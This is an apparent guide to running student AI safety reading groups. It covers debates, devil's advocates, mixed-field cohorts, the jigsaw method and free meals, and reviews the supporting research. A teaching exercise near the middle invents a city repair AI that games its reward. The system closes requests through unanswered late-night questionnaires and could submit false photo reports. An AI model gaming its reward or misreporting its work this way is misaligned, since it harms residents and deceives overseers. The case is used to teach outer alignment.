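At Carnegie Mellon, the plan for the first meeting of *AI, AGI, AI Safety* includes the instruction "Debate and discuss!" after a video about faulty AI systems, but the activity seems to have been an ordinary open discussion.

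The best account of a real debate comes from University College London, where a student group invited speakers to argue about AI risk in early 2024. *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate* reports that 60 to 70 people came, about ten times the usual attendance. The speakers disagreed about AI systems going out of control but agreed that misuse was a serious risk and that governments should regulate AI, so the event was less polarising than the organiser had feared. The organiser suspected that the speakers would have agreed less if the opponents had wanted to speed up AI development.

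When a speaker at one debate asked the audience who thought AI was an existential risk, about two thirds raised their hands. Nobody appears to have asked the same question both beforehand and afterward, so it is unclear whether the debate changed anyone's mind. The event does suggest that debates are good publicity. But the audience was there to watch, and a student who watches experts disagree doesn't practice building an argument.

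*Students debate AI governance at Waterloo AI Forum* (Momin, 2024) describes a student debate at the University of Waterloo in Canada with 40 places, judges and a cash prize. The motions included taxing AI to deal with unemployment and deciding which military uses of AI to permit. These topics suit students who haven't read any alignment papers, and a prize may attract people who would never join a reading group.

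Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), an advanced seminar on AI safety, had a format that a reading group could copy more directly. A panel of up to five students discussed a research paper for 30 to 45 minutes. One student presented it in eight minutes or less, two argued for accepting it, as if reviewing it for a conference, and two argued against. The critics had to be specific, for example by naming a missing experiment instead of calling the experiments unconvincing. Everyone else scored the paper before and after the panel.

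This works well because students can check claims about a paper's strengths and weaknesses against the text during the debate. It also depends on their understanding the paper. Princeton's students prepared for a grade and signed up for only two debates each over the term. Newcomers who are still learning what superposition means would probably spend the debate defending misunderstandings.

None of these accounts compares a debate with an ordinary discussion. They show that such events are feasible and can attract many people, but not that participants learn more or reason better.

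### Readings that reject the case for AI risk

A group can also cover opposing views through its readings. UVic AI's *AI Ethics Reading Group*, at the University of Victoria in Canada, devoted its seventh session, in July 2023, to "AI-optimist" readings. Each member chose at least one text arguing that the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI is not serious enough to be a priority. Two months later, the group read an article that called an AI pause humanity's best hope of avoiding extinction. The group recorded 42 sessions before it stopped running, but its public list gives only the topics, so it is unclear how the discussion of the optimist readings went.

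Letting each member choose a critical text is easy to organise and produces a range of objections. But people who accept the case for AI risk may pick a critic who is easy to refute, and nobody else will have read the text. It would be better for everyone to read one strong text chosen by a sceptic. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a good candidate because it argues that AI will spread through society gradually and that people can control it by fairly ordinary means. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) looks for gaps in each step of the argument for catastrophe, so it pairs well with a text that makes that argument.

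If critics appear only in the final week, participants will have spent two months learning to answer them before reading them. An organiser could instead assign an objection in the same week as the claim it disputes, for example by assigning a sceptic of inner misalignment in the week on inner alignment.

A sincere critic can also help to run the session. For *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328*, the online group's host prepared a joint presentation with Petr, a participant who disagreed with him about a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The host wrote that they had put a lot of effort into understanding each other. Few intro programmes have a well-prepared sceptic in every cohort, but one sceptic could visit several cohorts in the same week.

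### What experiments in other settings found

Johnson and colleagues reviewed studies comparing structured controversy with other ways of teaching. They measured differences as effect sizes, where 1 equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' results vary.

| Structured controversy compared with | Effect on achievement | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with a judge | 0.40 | 6 |
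| Groups that avoid disagreement and compromise quickly | 0.68 | 15 |
| Students working alone | 0.87 | 19 |

An effect of 0.40 would move an average student in a debate to about the 66th percentile, which is a useful gain. But the average is uncertain because the six results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.43. If they are treated as a simple sample, the 95 per cent range is roughly zero to 0.85. The advantage over debate in quality of reasoning was much larger, at 1.35, but came from a single study.

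The reviewers developed structured controversy and promote it. Their comparisons include groups that suppress disagreement, but an organiser needs a comparison with a facilitated discussion that has a good prompt. The review therefore gives some reason to choose structured controversy over an ordinary debate, but it doesn't show that either is better than think-pair-share.

The newer study by Vollmer and colleagues has a similar limitation. Its 116 students argued about whether a company should trust its staff to manage their own hours or make them clock in. Those in teams where the discussion seemed constructive said they had learned more. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers asked students how much they had learned instead of testing them.

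#### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that people could get the benefits of dissent by acting it out. In the first of two experiments she describes in Spirituality & Health, participants sat behind partitions in groups of four and used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted the messages each participant read, and in some groups one apparent member argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

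Although the arguments were word for word the same, people who faced a sincere dissenter wrote down thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one the group knew disagreed with it, and one whose view the group didn't know. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more than those who had faced any of the devil's advocates, even the one known to believe what she was saying. Nemeth's explanation, which she repeats in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other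 Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people don't engage properly with someone who is playing a role, because they can't persuade that person to change position.

Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment, conducted with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon, in which groups with a devil's advocate did much better at solving a murder mystery than groups without one. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. Those with a devil's advocate made better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish.

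These results are compatible. Roberto compared a devil's advocate with no assigned critic, while Nemeth mainly compared one with a sincere critic. Roberto's devil's advocates questioned assumptions and encouraged people to think differently, whereas Nemeth's followed a script and couldn't respond to the discussion. A murder mystery also has a correct answer, so a good question can expose a missed clue. In a reading group, a devil's advocate who asks "Which step of this argument are you least sure of?" is probably more useful than one who recites a case that nobody in the room believes.

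#### Arguing a side changes the arguer

People who argue for a position tend to move towards it, even when they didn't choose it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied this at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. It surveyed 473 debaters on 19 motions, after the 15 minutes of preparation and again after the debate.

Debaters were more likely to believe a factual claim if it helped their side. They also thought that teams arguing the same side in other rooms were more likely to win. On both measures, the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence that they also differed in how they divided money between charities was weak. Hearing the opposing case for an hour did not noticeably reduce the gap, and neither did a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers.

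The effect was only about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, so one debate is unlikely to convert anyone. But the participants were experienced debaters who knew their sides had been assigned at random. A newcomer who had never thought about slowing AI might be easier to persuade, although the study didn't test this.

This was partly because debaters had put more work into arguments for their own side. Swapping sides should help, because everyone then has to work on both cases. But this is an inference from that explanation. The researchers didn't measure it, because competitions don't include a swap.

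#### Like-minded groups

Discussion can also make a group more extreme when nobody is playing a role. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups of about six from the same city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were generally more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in private answers, and members of each group disagreed less with one another.

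One explanation is that people hear more arguments for the majority view. If six of eight participants favour slowing AI and everyone gives two arguments for their own view, the group hears 12 arguments for slowing AI and four against. Those who already favoured it leave with several new reasons, even if everyone was reasonable.

Discussion doesn't always make groups more extreme. In 2022 Robert Luskin and colleagues published an analysis of 21 Deliberative Polls, in which members of the public read balanced briefing papers and talk in moderated groups. Across 2,601 combinations of group and issue, they found no regular tendency for opinion to move towards the nearer extreme. The balanced texts and mix of opinions may well explain this. An introductory programme also has a moderator, but its readings usually favour one side and its members have chosen to come.

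### Do intro programmes steer newcomers?

A critic could argue that an intro programme is set up to produce agreement. The people who apply are already interested in AI risk, and the organisers may prefer those who seem receptive. Even Yale's lenient plan for its effective altruism fellowship excluded people who seemed plainly hostile to its ideas. Most of the readings are by people who think the risk is serious. The facilitator thinks so too, and decides how long the group discusses each objection. Participants who aren't convinced then stop coming, which makes the remaining group seem more certain.

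Organisers also have a stake in what participants conclude. Lucy and Josh write about what they learned at UBC on "converting interest into action", a sensible goal for a group that wants more people to work on the problem. But a facilitator with that goal may be disappointed if participants leave less worried about AI, even after an excellent discussion.

Organisers can reply that groups such as AI Safety USC openly want people to think for themselves, and that participants can leave whenever they like. A course on vaccines isn't propaganda just because most people finish it believing that vaccines work, and a programme may also persuade people because its arguments are good. Some people also agree before they attend. At the debate in London, the organiser guessed that fewer than a quarter of the audience had read much about AI safety, yet about two thirds considered AI an existential risk.

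The comparison with vaccines is the weakest part of this reply, because informed people disagree much more about AI risk. Neither a group's stated aim nor a survey of career interest can show what happens in its sessions. A better test is to ask participants to state the best objection in words that a sceptic would accept. Participants who were persuaded by the arguments should be able to do this, but those who only absorbed the group's opinion will probably offer a caricature.

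Structured controversy should reduce steering, because it gives both cases equal time and makes every participant argue both. A text chosen by a sceptic corrects the reading list, and a sincere critic in the room gives newcomers someone to agree with. Private scores at the start and end stop people from just following the majority. However, none of these measures affects who applies, and the facilitator still writes the briefs, so it would be sensible to have someone from each side check them.

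A devil's advocate could make the problem worse, particularly if the facilitator playing the role is known to worry about AI. On Nemeth's evidence, participants may respond by thinking of more reasons to worry, and then feel that they have considered the alternative. An assigned-side debate carries a similar risk if the organiser always gives newcomers the case for AI risk and has experienced members argue the sceptical side. Even structured controversy could backfire in its last step, when one doubter has to agree a joint position with three people who are convinced. The doubter can keep their view if the group allows a written note of disagreement.

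### Point-scoring, false balance and silence

Competition encourages people to focus on winning instead of learning. Johnson and colleagues found that students listened more openly in cooperative settings, while competitive settings tended to make them reject both opposing ideas and the people presenting them. At the debating competitions, speakers who already believed their assigned side got higher scores, so judges may reward conviction. A reading group can avoid most of this by having no judge, prize or winning side. The facilitator can also ask people to begin a rebuttal by saying what was right about the previous point.

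Because a debate gives both sides equal time, a newcomer may conclude that the evidence is equally strong on each side and that experts are evenly divided, whatever the motion. The facilitator should therefore finish by saying which claims are factually disputed, which are value judgements and which are wrong. Some of the best motions are about policy, because people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about what to do.

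Confident speakers enjoy debates, but quieter people may not. The study by Vollmer and colleagues is encouraging for quieter people, but only if the session goes well. Among students who usually avoided conflict, those in teams with a clearly constructive discussion rated their learning about one point higher on a five-point scale than those in teams with a clearly less constructive one. The difference was about a quarter of a point among students who rarely avoided conflict. A structured exercise may help quiet people by giving them a partner, a brief and a reason to speak, but they also seem to lose the most when it turns into a quarrel.

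Participants work in pairs, so nobody has to speak alone. K20 Center's *Constructive Controversy*, a teaching guide from the University of Oklahoma, recommends adjusting the timings and steps to the group, so a facilitator can let a nervous participant present from notes or write the joint position. Someone who objects to defending a particular view, for instance because of a strong moral conviction about military AI, can question both sides instead. The first debate should come after two or three ordinary meetings, when people know each other well enough not to take a rebuttal personally.

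## How can one discussion serve students from different fields?

Some participants stay quiet because they can't follow the vocabulary. Suppose a cohort has three computer scientists, two philosophers, two policy students and a biologist. Someone says that a model "overfits to its reward model", meaning it has learned to get high scores from an automatic grader instead of doing the task well. Two people nod and the discussion continues. The biologist could ask what the phrase means, but she would have to admit in front of seven people that she doesn't know. Asking is even harder when the phrase comes up again ten minutes later.

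People may defer to whoever knows most about machine learning, even on other subjects. A computer scientist who can explain how to train a network has no special knowledge of whether governments would obey a treaty, but policy students may hesitate to disagree.

When a philosophy student asks "Whose values should the system follow?", a more technical participant may reply that the question is too vague to work on. Sometimes that is fair, because the group could talk for 20 minutes without identifying anything the answer would affect. The facilitator can make the question more specific by asking which decision would change if the answer did.

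The reading list can make this worse. Lucy and Josh point out that when a course assigns a simple blog post and then a technical paper, the same student may find one boring and get lost in the other. A single textbook avoids these jumps, but a chapter of medium difficulty may still be too easy for the computer scientists and too hard for the philosophers.

### Separate or mixed cohorts

At UBC, Lucy and Josh grouped participants in their first intro programme by availability and roughly how much they knew about the technical side. Participants in the technical programme run by AISST at Harvard should already be familiar with deep neural networks, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and stochastic gradient descent (improving a network through many small corrections). AISST may also group cohorts by experience. It covers governance in a separate policy programme, and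 students can take both.

According to Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs*, the student group's intro seminars need no technical background and have covered topics from interpretability to AI's role in US-China relations. Someone presents the topic and stops for questions and group discussion, and the organisers explicitly encourage "dumb" questions. The in-depth reading groups also accept people from any field, but preferably with some prior knowledge, which a philosopher could gain from the seminars.

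Separating students by level can let more experienced groups read harder papers without repeating explanations of basics like gradient descent. Beginners may also ask more questions when everyone else is a beginner.

Mixing students from different fields helps because many alignment questions need more than one kind of expertise. A policy cohort could spend an hour designing a legal limit on training large models without anyone knowing whether an inspector could detect a violation, while a technical cohort might work on improving a test for dangerous behaviour and never ask who would make a company use it. Mixing is also easier for a small programme. An organiser who divides 12 people into three tracks of four needs three facilitators, and if 40 per cent of the students drop out, each track will probably shrink to two or three people.

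Mixing people at random often leaves someone as the only person from their field. If one participant in ten studies philosophy, a random cohort of eight has a 43 per cent chance of having no philosopher (0.9⁸), a 38 per cent chance of having exactly one and a 19 per cent chance of having two or more. An organiser with four philosophers and four cohorts should probably put two in each of two cohorts. The other two cohorts lose a philosopher's perspective, but a philosopher who has another in the group is less likely to drop a question after one dismissive reply.

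Organisers disagree about whether to choose people by skill or by motivation. Those at OASIS 3.0 rejected the claim that talent should come first. The example given for that claim was that a technical programme should turn away someone who is highly motivated but has no experience of computer science or machine learning. Some groups require applicants to be in at least their third year and to have taken a machine-learning course, while others keep their intro programmes fairly open. The organisers agreed that any group should make exceptions for particularly exciting people, and they also recommended splitting cohorts by machine-learning experience.

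A prerequisite such as Harvard's is a reasonable compromise, because a motivated philosopher could learn the basic concepts before the programme starts but couldn't complete a computer science degree in that time. Separating participants makes most sense when the texts are research papers, and organisers should then group them by what they know rather than what they study. A mixed cohort seems better for an introductory programme that mainly reads essays, provided the facilitator changes how the group works.

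### A shared vocabulary

The easiest change is to have everyone read a half-page primer at the first meeting. It only needs to explain a few things. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers so that the model scores better on a measure the developers choose. The developers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they may not know exactly what the model has learned. Someone who understands this can follow an argument about outer and inner alignment without knowing any calculus.

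A glossary should also include ordinary words that have a technical meaning. Nobody asks about these, because everyone thinks they already know them.

| Word | Meaning in machine learning | What someone from another field may hear |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule by which a system chooses its next action | A law or a government's plan |
| Agent | A system that takes actions to reach a goal | Someone who acts for reasons and can be held responsible |
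| Value | The reward a system can expect from its present situation | Something worth caring about |
| Bias | A systematic error, or a number inside a network | Unfair treatment of a group of people |

Two people can argue for ten minutes about whether an AI system is "really an agent" when one of them only meant that it can send emails. To help avoid this, the group can keep a glossary on the table and add to it each week. If the group uses reading roles, the "concept enricher" can maintain it.

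Mixed pairs help people use the new vocabulary. In a think-pair-share, the facilitator can pair a computer scientist with a policy student and ask the policy student to write the pair's answer to a technical question. The computer scientist then has to explain the mechanism well enough for the policy student to write it down. They swap roles on policy questions so that one partner doesn't end up tutoring the other for the whole programme.

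### Hiding people's backgrounds

At Berkeley, Ninell and Karan asked participants not to mention their backgrounds, an idea Karan got from a conversation with Sam Brown. The organisers wanted to stop people from deferring to more experienced members and to make everyone explain what they knew. A participant could argue that a training method would fail and say why, but couldn't say "I worked for this organisation, so I know."

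The organisers thought the rule worked surprisingly well. People questioned each other a lot, seemed to defer less and had to think harder about their own claims. Some "math/science signaling" remained, because familiarity with certain ideas still revealed people's training, but Ninell and Karan found this much milder than appeals to a former employer.

Every group had the rule, and other things may also have reduced deference. The groups were small and the facilitators were new to the course, so nobody had much authority. The rule may matter more among the summer visitors in Berkeley, many of whom had come to train for work on AI safety, than among first-year students with no former employers to mention.

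The drawback of the rule is that nobody knows whom to ask. If a participant has spent a summer in a government department that inspects factories, the group would benefit from hearing how companies hide violations. She can still describe what she knows, but nobody will turn to her when the subject comes up.

#### Facts that only one person knows

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the remaining facts were neutral.

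In 18 groups, every member read all the facts, and 83 per cent of these groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each of the four members read all of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones. Each member got a different pair, so the group together still had all eight. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

Discussion slightly reduced the share of people who preferred A, when it should have filled the gaps in what each member knew. This happened even though the researchers had warned everyone that the others might have different information. Seven of the 38 groups did choose A, but each happened to include at least two people who had favoured him from the start.

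Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each person has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one person knows has a 30 per cent chance. People also tend to remember and mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better when their members disagreed about whether B or C was best, but arguing about those two poor options didn't help the groups discover the good one.

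The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for a reading group. The researchers took away the descriptions before the discussion, so participants had to rely on memory, whereas a reading group can keep its texts open. But the mechanism still applies to a mixed cohort. All eight people have read the essay, so they talk about it. Only the policy student knows how safety inspectors work in other industries, and she may not realise that the others don't know this.

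Later studies confirm the pattern. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed information that not everyone had.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering nearly 4,800 groups to calculate correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

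| What the researchers compared | Correlation | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing facts that only one member knew, with team performance | 0.50 | 25 |
| Talking openly in general, with team performance | 0.32 | 19 |
| Cooperation during discussion, with sharing information | 0.57 | 14 |
| A structured discussion, with sharing information | 0.41 | 13 |
| Similarity between members, with sharing information | 0.22 | 9 |

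The last row is a problem for anyone who favours mixed cohorts, because teams of similar people shared more information, even though teams of different people had more to gain from sharing it. An organiser who mixes fields and then simply asks what everyone thought may therefore get a group that shares less despite having more to gain. Structure and cooperation were more strongly related to sharing than similarity was, which suggests that a good exercise could more than make up for the difference. However, these findings come mostly from separate sets of studies, and some of the correlations don't show what caused what.

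The preference for familiar facts also seemed stronger in tasks with no demonstrably correct answer, and many questions in alignment are of this kind. Only four studies measured the preference in such tasks, so the result is tentative.

#### Saying who knows what

Groups do better when members know who has which information. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser et al., 1995) describes an experiment in which groups of three tried to solve a murder mystery. Each member read a version with some of the crucial clues missing. When the researchers told the group who had extra information about each suspect, members mentioned more of the clues that only one person had, and the group was more likely to identify the murderer. Telling each person privately that they would know more about one suspect had no such benefit.

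Most of the group may need to know who has relevant expertise. In an experiment its researchers summarised for Social Science Space (2013), groups made a decision about a fictional company, with one member better informed than the rest. Groups discussed that member's information much more thoroughly if a majority knew who the expert was before the discussion began.

A facilitator can follow both these results and the Berkeley rule, though they seem to conflict. Participants in the experiments were told who had read about which suspect, not who had the most impressive career. A facilitator could therefore ban "I worked for this organisation" and still announce that Maria has read the page on inspections and Tom the page on how the reward works. People would know whom to ask, and Maria would still have to give reasons. Her knowledge would also be easier to check, since anyone could read her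 page.

### The jigsaw method

The jigsaw method turns such roles into a lesson. Elliot Aronson and his colleagues designed it to reduce racial conflict in newly desegregated American schools. *Uncovering the relationship between working memory and performance in the Jigsaw classroom* describes four steps:

1. The teacher divides the class into home groups and gives each member of a group a different part of the lesson to read alone.
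2. Everyone who has read the same part meets in an expert group to make sure they understand it.
3. People return to their home groups and teach each other their parts.
4. Each student may take a quiz on the whole lesson.

Expert groups distinguish this format from ordinary peer teaching. A philosopher who has misread her page can find out from two other people with the same page before she teaches the mistake to anyone else.

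The evidence that jigsaw classes learn more is disappointing. In *Do jigsaw classrooms improve learning outcomes?*, Stanczak, Darnon and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments comparing jigsaw with individual work or with ordinary teaching of the same material. They didn't find the expected improvement in learning, either in the separate experiments or in an analysis that combined them. In *Learning With Jigsaw*, Vives, Poletti and colleagues noted that the evidence for such a popular method seemed scant and mixed, then reviewed 69 studies from 1978 to 2022.

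Jigsaw may still have social benefits. *Effects of the Jigsaw method on student educational outcomes* cites an earlier analysis of 95 studies of cooperative learning. In that analysis, students who cooperated liked each other more than students who competed did (by 0.68 standard deviations) or students who worked alone did (by 0.55). But the analysis covered many kinds of cooperation, not just jigsaw.

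Jigsaw is therefore better suited to a problem that the group has to solve together than to teaching a concept such as inner alignment. The research on unshared information supports this use because it shows that groups need help to bring out what each member knows. But the studies measured decisions about suspects and candidates, and nobody seems to have tested jigsaw in an alignment group.

### One flawed reward, three questions

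The following exercise takes about half an hour. The case is invented, but a participant needs no technical knowledge to understand it.

A city uses an AI system to handle requests for street repairs, including scheduling the crews and writing to residents. Its developers trained it by giving it one point for every request it closed within a week. A request closed when a crew reported a repair, or when the resident didn't answer a follow-up message within two days. The system learned to send long questionnaires late on Friday nights, which few people answered. Previously, 600 of the 1,000 weekly requests closed on time, all of them after a repair. Now 900 close on time, but the crews make only 350 repairs.

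The system's reward has risen by half while the number of repairs has fallen by about 40 per cent. Training made the system very good at earning points, but the developers gave points for the wrong thing, so this is a failure of outer alignment.

The facilitator then hands out three questions and tells everyone who has which:

- For the computer scientist: What could the city reward that requires a repair, and which repairs would the system choose in order to earn the most points?
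- For the philosopher: When the crews can't do everything, how much more should a dangerous repair count than a minor one, and why?
- For the policy student: Who should check the reports, how many could they check, and what should a false report cost?

The computer scientist also gets the crews' timetable. Fixing a street light takes one hour and filling a dangerous pothole takes four. She suggests one point for each repair that a crew documents with a photograph, then notices that the system will leave the potholes, because 40 hours of work can earn 40 points from lights but only 10 from potholes. A pothole has to be worth more than four points for the system to choose it over lights. She can calculate this threshold from the timetable, but she can't use the timetable to decide whether a pothole should be worth that much.

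The philosopher argues that a dark street is usually a nuisance, while a deep pothole can kill a cyclist, so the city should protect people from serious injury first, even if working lights would please more residents. She proposes ten points for a dangerous pothole, which makes the repair worth 2.5 points per hour, compared with one for a light. At three points, the repair would have been worth only 0.75 points per hour, and the system would still have left the potholes unrepaired. Her question might have sounded vague in an open discussion, but here it determines which streets the crews visit. She also points out that a resident who gives up on a questionnaire hasn't agreed that the problem is solved, so the system shouldn't close a request just because the resident didn't respond.

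The policy student asks what happens if the system submits an old photograph. A false report uses no crew time and would now earn ten points. If inspectors visit one in 20 reported repairs, a false report goes undetected 95 per cent of the time. To deter false reports, the penalty, P, must satisfy 0.05 × P > 0.95 × 10, so it must be more than 190 points. If inspectors visit one in five, a penalty above 40 is enough. He also wants the inspectors to work for the city, because the company that supplies the system has a reason not to look for its failures.

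Together, the students write new rules for the system in three sentences. A good answer might be: "A documented repair earns ten points for a dangerous pothole and one for a street light. An unanswered message never closes a request. City inspectors visit one reported repair in five, and the system deducts 50 points for every false report."

Each answer depends on the others. For example, the policy student couldn't have set the penalty until the philosopher had chosen the ten points. Without the computer scientist, the group might have given a pothole three points and wondered why nothing changed. It would have had a precise reward for fixing lights while cyclists got hurt if the philosopher had been missing, and without the policy student it would have given the system a reason to invent ten-point repairs.

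With six people, the facilitator can put two on each question for eight minutes, then form two groups of three for the joint task. With eight, two questions get three people each and the third gets two, and the joint groups have four members. The two groups will probably choose different weights for the pothole, which gives them something to argue about at the end. A fast group can also consider what would happen if the system learned to predict which repairs the inspectors would visit.

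Students don't need a philosophy background to answer the philosopher's question, so a cohort of computer scientists can do the same exercise. In a mixed cohort, the facilitator should sometimes give people a question from outside their field. If the philosopher always gets the ethics question, the others may conclude that ethics isn't their job.

### A mixed course in Japan

In *Beyond Prompting* (AAAI, 2026), Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen give the most detailed recent account of teaching alignment to a mixed class. They ran a seven-week postgraduate course at a private science and engineering university in Japan. Exchange students, including undergraduates, could also join. The 35 students in 2024 worked in seven fixed groups, each with a leader, and none had to write code.

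Each Wednesday morning session lasted three and a half hours. After five minutes on the day's questions, students had 100 minutes of lectures or invited talks, interrupted by short think-pair-share exercises. They took a ten-minute break, then spent 60 minutes working on a problem in their groups and preparing a slide. The groups presented their work and questioned each other for 30 minutes, and the session ended with a five-minute summary.

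Tan and colleagues call the design discussion-first, although the lectures and talks took more time than the group work. Students studied capabilities first, spending two weeks on machine learning and basic generative models. They were introduced to alignment in the third week and studied it in more depth in the fifth and sixth. In the fourth week, each group chose one failure, such as a flawed reward, and presented the risk, some ways to test for it and one or two remedies. The final project was a report and presentation of the same kind. One group later developed its project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

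At the end, 19 of the 35 students answered an anonymous survey. It asked about three aims: understanding the basics of machine learning, knowing its range of applications, and reasoning about ethics and safety. For each aim, 16 of the 19 (84 per cent) said they had at least somewhat achieved it. Sixteen were also satisfied with the course overall, and 15 said they had taken an active part.

These figures show little more than that a course without coding can satisfy most survey respondents. If none of the 16 students who didn't respond had achieved the aims, the share would fall from 84 to 46 per cent. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was voluntary, relied on students' own judgements and took place only once. They gave no tests before and after the course. Students also earned credit, and attendance counted for 20 per cent of the grade. All the regular students came from science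 and engineering, so the course is better evidence on mixing levels of knowledge than on mixing engineers with philosophers.

An intro programme can learn the most from its least satisfied students. For each aim, two of the 19 students said they hadn't achieved it at all. Tan and colleagues observed that a minority had started out knowing very little machine learning and found it hard to contribute until the third or fourth week of a seven-week course. Students who missed an early session also struggled to rejoin the discussion, and a few had expected to write code.

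The teachers planned to add two or three short introductory videos with a quiz to help beginners catch up before the course started. They also wanted to demonstrate failures in five to eight minutes each, because many of the students who asked for more technical content seemed to want something visible rather than a full programming class. For quieter students, they planned rotating discussion roles with checklists and a one-minute written reflection at the end. A student group could copy all of this with few resources, although it should probably cover the introductory material in the first meeting if it has promised no homework.

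### Disagreement about which risks to discuss

Students from different fields may also want to talk about different dangers. Lucy and Josh's leadership team at UBC had concerns ranging from extinction to autonomous warfare and deepfakes, so they decided to cover them all but emphasise catastrophic risks. People who were mainly worried about extinction were then consistently outnumbered. Lucy and Josh describe a tug-of-war in which most members wanted to spend more time on present-day risks than the founders had intended. They later focused their programmes on extreme risks, but weren't sure how members felt about the change.

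Diverse views also made UBC's open discussion group hard to keep together, but its format may have contributed. Participants suggested the topics, and the group was somewhere between a reading group and a social event, so people could arrive with different topics in mind and no shared text to return to. The same people might have done much better with one case and one joint task.

Lucy and Josh advise a group that wants to focus on catastrophic risks to start small, establish that focus in its culture and then expand. This would probably prevent conflict over what to discuss. But the people most likely to object could then arrive after everyone else has settled the question, which would make the steering described in the previous section more likely.

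An organiser can avoid much of the conflict by advertising the group's focus clearly. At OASIS 3.0, organisers voted 9 to 0.5 that groups should explicitly mention catastrophic risks, and 8 to 0.5 that they should try to work with any AI ethics club on campus. They suggested joint social events and speakers, but thought a joint intro programme could dilute a group's focus. A student who mainly cares about discrimination in hiring can then choose the ethics club, the alignment programme or both.

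The group in Buenos Aires took a gentler approach, presenting its course as an exploration of AI's risks and effects on society and introducing the more serious dangers through the readings. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular and found the field much bigger than she had expected. She is only one person, and others may feel misled if a course on AI and society turns out to be mostly about extinction.

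Newcomers may have a different worry. In a 2021 survey that Tan and colleagues reproduce, 58 per cent of Japanese students named unemployment as their moral concern about AI. An intro programme can often choose cases that matter to both sides. The repair system harms residents today, and a much more capable system with a flawed reward could do far more damage. Someone who cares about neglected neighbourhoods and someone who cares about extinction can both work on the harm to residents, then argue about whether the greater damage is likely.

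## Do free meals raise attendance?

Members of a mixed group can only pool their knowledge if they keep attending. The student programmes at MIT, Harvard, Irvine, Lausanne and Carnegie Mellon all provide free meals, and many organisers believe this helps attendance. None of the organisers quoted below compared people who got dinner with people who didn't. The best study of free food and attendance looked at a hospital lecture series, where average attendance rose by 38 per cent after the organisers began giving out sandwiches.

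### Four things a meal might do

| A meal might... | Evidence that it does |
|---|---|
| Attract applicants | More people apply when the same advert mentions dinner |
| Bring participants back | Of the people who come in week one, more are still coming in week eight if the group serves dinner |
| Make an evening session practical | Dinner raises attendance at 6 pm but makes little difference at 3 pm |
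| Give people time to talk informally | People who eat together get to know each other better than people who take the same food home |

An advert that promises dinner may attract more applicants to a reading group, but a larger share of them may drop out within a few weeks because they don't care much about AI.

The third effect is the easiest to believe without a study. A session from 6 to 8 pm overlaps with dinner for many students, so if the reading group doesn't provide food, they have to choose between attending and eating. Sandwiches solve this problem about as well as a restaurant meal.

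Whether people chat over the meal depends on the timetable. If they eat during the first silent reading, they don't talk. An organiser who wants them to get to know each other has to set aside perhaps 15 minutes, an eighth of a two-hour session, or invite people to stay afterwards.

### What organisers report

Lucy and Josh thought their intro programme at UBC had kept more people than other groups' programmes, but they weren't sure why. One explanation they offered was that few clubs at UBC provide free meals. If so, free dinners may help less on a campus where several clubs already provide free food.

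UBC's coding programme also served dinner and lost few people. Its facilitator attributed this mostly to luck, but thought food was probably the most important thing the group had done to keep people. Participants could also arrive late, leave early and work at their own pace, which may have helped.

Organisers in the 2024 exercise, which gathered views from 13 groups, similarly said that good food could significantly improve retention in different kinds of programme, and that dinner was often a good choice for an evening intro programme. The workshop poll included no claim about food, so it is unclear how many organisers agreed.

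After running their groups in Berkeley, Ninell and Karan proposed that attendance depends on food, social interest and motivation. In their theory, more of one makes up for less of another, but if any of the three is missing entirely, the others can't make up for it. They also put out snacks at the first meeting to show that it was official and that they valued the people who came.

The first half of the theory is plausible, since a student fascinated by alignment will probably come without free food. The second half is too strong, because the 2021 online programme kept most of its participants without providing dinner. People on a video call can eat at home, though, so food may still matter more for groups that meet on campus.

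### Free lunch at a hospital lecture

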